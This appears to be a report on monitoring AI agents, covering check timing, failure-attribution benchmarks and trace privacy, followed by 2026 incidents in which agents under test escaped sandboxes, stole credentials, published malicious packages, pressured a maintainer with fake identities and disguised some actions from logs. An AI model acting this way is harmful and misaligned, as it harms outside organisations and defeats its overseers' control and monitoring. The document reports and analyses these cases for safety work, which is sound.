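A check can prevent harm only if detecting the problem and responding to it take less time than the damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds. A reviewer who opened an alarm five minutes later could have started the recovery but not stopped the deletion. Jackson and Khan contrast their analytics agent, whose mistakes take hours or days to affect a decision, with agents that have access to email or money, which can do harm in seconds.

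Only checks that run before a tool call takes effect can block it. These include access tokens with narrow permissions, the refund limit and a rule against refunding the same order twice. A model judge can also review a few high-risk calls before they go through, but every false alarm delays a customer. At a 1% false-alarm rate, judging each day's 20,000 refunds would delay about 200 customers.

If the shop holds each payment for an hour, the judge can flag the mixer refund after two minutes and staff can cancel it. At 3 a.m., this works only if someone is on duty or the harness extends the hold automatically. Drift alarms, complaints and weekly reviews mostly arrive after the payment has gone out, so they help improve the next release instead.

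A monitor might also stop a run before the harmful step. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studied 47 failed programming runs by continuing them from different points. The median decisive step came 28% of the way through a run, which leaves plenty of time to intervene. In 40 of the runs, an explicit sign of failure appeared after that step.

Recognising the problem that early is much harder. Zhao and colleagues scored early-warning methods by how often they ranked a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing would score 0.5. On customer-service runs, no method scored 0.70 or higher at any stage. Scores were higher on programming runs, but ranking those runs by size alone scored 0.79 a quarter of the way through. A live monitor could not use that result directly, because no one can tell when a run is a quarter complete until it ends.

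*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) reports that its best monitors caught about 44% of failures when allowed to wrongly stop up to 20% of successful runs. At those rates, a system with 100 failures in a million runs would interrupt about 200,000 successful runs to catch 44 failures. The trade-off may be reasonable on a benchmark where agents often fail and stopping a run does no harm.

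Checks before a run starts can also be imprecise. Zhao and colleagues tested whether software could spot unnecessary permissions in 1,187 agent configurations. The best method scored 0.695 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission. A person who knows the job should still decide what the agent may do.

### Finding the responsible step

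After a failure, someone has to find out where the run went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) set out to automate this for multi-agent systems. They call a step decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps accordingly, would have made the run succeed. If several steps qualify, they treat the earliest as the cause.

Three experts spent 84 hours annotating 184 failures for a dataset called Who&When, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their annotations at first. GPT-4o then tried to identify the responsible agent and the step containing the mistake using three methods: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, and repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time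 found the exact step 14.2% of the time, compared with an expected 11.6% for random guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, the accuracy of all three methods was close to zero.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentScope, a tool that gives the model more structure by converting a trace into a graph of each step's purpose, action and result, with links between dependent steps. The tool then checks separately for ten types of failure, such as a loop, stopping too early, or an action that contradicts the agent's stated plan. Finally, a model chooses the candidate failure that best explains the bad result. Zhao and colleagues instead gave newer models the whole trace, with long steps truncated.

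| Method | Exact step found, short runs (up to 10 steps) | Exact step found, longer runs |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12–19% (two published estimates) | 4% |
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| AgentScope with GPT-4o (Bi and colleagues) | 29–32% | 22–26% |
| AgentScope with GPT-5.1 (Bi and colleagues) | 25% | 22% |
| AgentScope with DeepSeek-V3.2 (Bi and colleagues) | 37–38% | 24–26% |
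| GPT-5.5, whole trace (Zhao and colleagues) | 45% | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, whole trace (Zhao and colleagues) | 45–50% | Not tested |

With GPT-5.1, AgentScope did about as well as the simple step-by-step method on these runs, so its structure seems to help some models much more than others. Bi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 77.78% when any answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. In a 10-step run, always answering "step 5" would meet that standard for seven of the ten possible positions. Zhang and colleagues left the short runs out of their own test of near misses because the leeway would inflate the results. *DeFA* (2026) reports a similar gap for a step-by-step judge on Who&When, which found the exact step 22% to 27% of the time and came within three steps about 60% of the time.

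Some of the disagreement is about which mistake to look for. Who&When generally marks the first mistake, while AgentScope selects the one with the greatest effect on the result, which may come later in the same chain. A team writing a test based on an incident usually needs the first mistake.

AgentScope found the exact step of the failure in 28% to 35% of the runs in AgentErrata, a set of 303 runs with planted failures, compared with 1% to 18% for the simpler methods. However, Bi and colleagues planted the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for.

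Inserting an error into a run can also leave clues to its location. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a collection of 12,326 failed runs made by inserting an error into successful ones. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that in one part of the collection, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models trained on those runs located the error at least 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao added relevant reasoning after the error, the models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points.

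On another dataset, a simple classifier that saw only the words of the current turn tied with GPT-4.1 at 50.3%. On naturally occurring failures, the classifier scored 20.0% and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5%. A company should therefore test a diagnostic tool on failures from its own agents before relying on it.

A judge that is right half the time can help a reviewer decide where to start reading, but it can't establish the cause. It may be more useful across many failures. Zhang and colleagues found that all three of their methods correctly identified the agent responsible for the most failures in one system, although they were often wrong about individual runs. Speed also limits where a team can use diagnosis. In a sample of 20 traces, AgentScope took from about 25 seconds for a four-step run to 750 seconds for a 120-step run, so even the fastest diagnosis took longer than the PocketOS deletion.

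### The cost and privacy of traces

Storing traces is usually cheaper than having a model read them. If an average refund produces 10,000 tokens, or about 40 kilobytes, 20,000 refunds a day take up less than a gigabyte. At an assumed price of $2 per million tokens, a judge that read every trace would cost $400 a day, while one that read the riskiest 5% would cost $20. Long tasks cost far more to judge because a single trace can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to any one failure. The cost also depends on the method. Zhang and colleagues' step-by-step diagnosis used 87,720 tokens per log, about five times as many as reading the log once.

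A refund trace may contain a customer's name, address, purchases and anything else they typed. Răduță and colleagues' system removes personal data before the text reaches the model's supplier. The shop can replace each name and order number with its own code, used every time it appears, so reviewers can still see when two calls concern the same order. It can let only a few people see the key that links the codes to the original details.

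Deleting personal data after publication may not undo its release. Zhao and colleagues first published their agent configurations with the original task descriptions, some of which included contact details for the people who wrote them. They have since deleted the descriptions, but the old versions are still in the project's public history. A scan of the current files for seven kinds of identifier found none, though the researchers caution that indirect identifiers could remain.

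Companies may also have reasons to keep traces for purposes other than monitoring. *TrajectoryDB* lists building an agent's memory and training new models among the uses of traces. Deleting the original trace would not remove a customer's details from that memory or model, so the shop should decide separately whether to allow those uses. It needs the full traces until customers can no longer dispute a payment, which may take months. After that, it can delete most of them and keep the confirmed failures as tests, replacing the real customers with invented ones.

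## When evaluation runs do real harm

The monitoring described so far covers agents working for customers, but in 2026 several of the most serious published cases of agents harming outsiders began in test runs. Developers often watched these runs less closely than their products.

An agent under test carries out its tool calls just as it would in live use. If the refund shop's test copy still held the live payment key, a failed trial would send real money. Such a test is therefore a form of deployment, and in some ways it is riskier than running a product. Developers set very hard tasks, run them thousands of times and switch off safeguards to find out what the model can do. OpenAI acknowledges that its research runs often lack the safeguards it uses for customers. A test also has no customers to complain when an agent does something strange.

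### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. In the test, ExploitGym, agents must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden string as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone and offline, but agents used a shared service for installing software to exchange messages and reach the internet.

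Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, independently examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and had worked out the hidden strings by other means, but believed the grader would reject an answer found the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging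 Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores. A few agents objected in their written reasoning and left the board.

The counts are approximate. OpenAI set the period under review and could redact non-public information, and the three investigators relied on often unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long traces. The investigators found that an agent had successfully disguised some of its actions in about 7% of the traces they evaluated. OpenAI says that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator needs some evidence that the agent cannot reach, such as a separate network log.

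### Anthropic, Irregular and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into three organisations. In the most serious case, four runs of Opus 4.7 took credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application.

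The prompts had told all three models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environment. Anthropic therefore considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The misunderstanding explains why the models attacked real systems at first, but not why Opus 4.7 continued. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real. The research model stopped when it reached that conclusion. Anthropic is encouraged that its newest model behaved best, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

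Irregular tests models for several leading developers. Meta's Muse Spark also broke into an outside company's systems, after what a Meta spokesperson called a misconfiguration by Irregular (quoted in Willison, 2026). Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models did the same during Irregular's tests. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini carried out three intrusions during these tests and stopped each time after identifying the target as real.

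Developers hire outside evaluators partly to get an independent view of their models. But when four developers use the same contractor, a fault in its environments can expose outsiders to all four developers' models. CyberScoop reports that Irregular told the public internet access had been "unintentionally made available". The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* notes that the company did not give the total number of incidents.

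The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access for a cybersecurity task. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so the 10 runs are a poor guide to how often this would happen elsewhere.

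### Who noticed, and how late

| Case | Who noticed | Delay | Check that could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | Nine days from the start of the intrusion to the link | A monitor that reads agents' reasoning, which OpenAI already used elsewhere |
| Anthropic's models at three organisations | Anthropic, in the review that followed OpenAI's disclosure | About three months for the earliest runs | A test of network access beforehand, or live monitoring of the logs |
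| AISI's test | AISI's security team, which saw unusual network traffic | Up to three days | Monitoring designed for the test |

The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Other cases took even longer to become public. Bouke records that an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June. OpenAI detected this 54 days later and disclosed it 44 days after that.

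OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to ExploitGym, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to stop. A week later, the agents' activity crashed the package service, and the security team found that the agents had gained administrator control. The team made repairs and let cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

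An alarm went off two weeks before the intrusion, but people decided to let the run continue. The staff who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, although colleagues had seen one in May. A better monitor would have helped only if its alerts had reached someone prepared to stop the test.

OpenAI says its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the intrusion. This is plausible, but the company already knew about the incident when it improved its monitoring, and it gives no false-alarm rate in either of its two accounts. The response also has to be quick. On 19 July, the first shutdowns came about five and a half hours after the alert that finally exposed the activity, and in that time the agents gained administrator access to the research cluster.

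### What 22 incidents had in common

Bouke audited 22 incident reports published between January 2025 and September 2026. Twenty-one of the incidents occurred in testing or training, and one in ordinary use. This doesn't show that testing is more dangerous than ordinary use, because the audit required a primary source, such as a report by the developer, the evaluator or a regulator, and many companies whose agents fail at work never publish one.

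In 19 of the 22 incidents, Bouke found open network access from an environment that was meant to be isolated. The count includes AISI's test, where the access was deliberate. It also combines faults that need different fixes. At Irregular, someone left a connection open by mistake. A tester could have found it by trying to reach an outside address from the test machine before the first run. At OpenAI, the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in a service they were allowed to use. The same check might have found no problem there, so OpenAI needed a second barrier that would hold if the first failed.

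Bouke separates the agent's part in an escape from the environment's with the formula e = a × b. In it, e is the chance that an attempt has an effect outside the permitted scope, a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope, and b is the chance that the environment lets it succeed. In one experiment Bouke cites, agents tried a prohibited action in 82% of runs and carried one out in 41%, so b was roughly one half. Incident reports usually describe only the attempt that succeeded, so nobody can calculate a or b from them. What an agent tries also depends partly on what the environment offers, so a and b are not fully separate.

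The formula helps explain why impossible tasks are dangerous. If an agent can't finish its task, the run continues until the agent stops safely, escapes or runs out of attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of an escape (e) and a 0.9% chance of a safe stop (g). With no limit on attempts, the share of runs that end in an escape is e / (e + g), or 10%, and it rises to 100% if the agent never stops safely.

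OpenAI's figures fit this pattern. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. This ratio doesn't account for the number of attempts, and agents probably made more attempts at the unsolved tasks. In AISI's test, some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly, so impossible tasks are not the whole explanation.

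Agents also need a working way to stop. Bouke describes a January test in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, but a misconfiguration made the command fail. It then tried to give up seven more times. A way to stop can also reduce cheating. On one set of tasks in *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark whose tests contradict the instructions, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it could flag a task for a person.

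### What the developers changed

OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym by 20 July, and five days later it stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards) for the latest models it planned to release. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that this pause lasted two weeks and that its largest planned run, which it had also put on hold, restarted on 28 August.

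OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the default on 27 June would have been to stop the run. Half an hour would have been enough in July if the monitor had given the day's warning that OpenAI claims, but it would be far too slow for an action like the PocketOS deletion. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for alerts that nobody answers.

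Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious traces. It promised more continuous monitoring of test runs and stricter checks on contractors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, mentions a temporary halt in training. Anthropic's follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), describes a narrower pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments.

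AISI now requires test teams to justify internet access. It is adding live monitoring that can block actions, checking that tasks are solvable by the intended route, and auditing past tests for similar behaviour. METR wants every AI company to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation, according to The Decoder.

Someone also has to decide when a test may run with fewer safeguards. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questions how the company makes that decision. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed using safety cases, which are one possible answer. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long relied on them. For a test run, it could set out what the agent can reach, how the team checked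 this, who is watching and who can stop the run. But a safety case can be wrong if its evidence is flawed. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the intrusion, so a safety case written in June could have cited those results and still been wrong. An outside reviewer who tried to break the sandbox would have been a better safeguard than the document alone.

### Whether to test less

One could read these incidents as an argument against large-scale testing, because showing that a failure is rare takes thousands or even millions of runs, and each run gives the agent another chance to do harm. Anthropic had six harmful runs in 141,006, or about 43 per million. The organisations that the agents broke into had not agreed to take part. Some of the danger came from the test conditions. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall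 more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the harness and instructions from its products.

That result also supports the reply that developers should keep testing, but with safeguards as strong as those in their products. Anthropic says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked the behaviour it found. Developers can't switch on every safeguard, because a test with a filter that blocks hacking measures the filter as well as the model. But isolation, monitoring, a limit on attempts and someone with the authority to stop the run don't hide what the model can do, so developers can make these at least as strict in a test as in a product.

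Testing less would also leave much of the danger in place. OpenAI's agents first built a message board and reached the internet in May, during training, so cancelling ExploitGym would not have prevented that. Developers who did not test for this behaviour would also be more likely to discover it through their customers.

The reply is convincing for tests that can run in a sealed environment, but weaker for tests like AISI's, where the internet connection makes the test realistic but also creates the risk. A team that needs the connection could start with ten runs, have a person watch each one, and add more only after checking the network log, as in a canary release.
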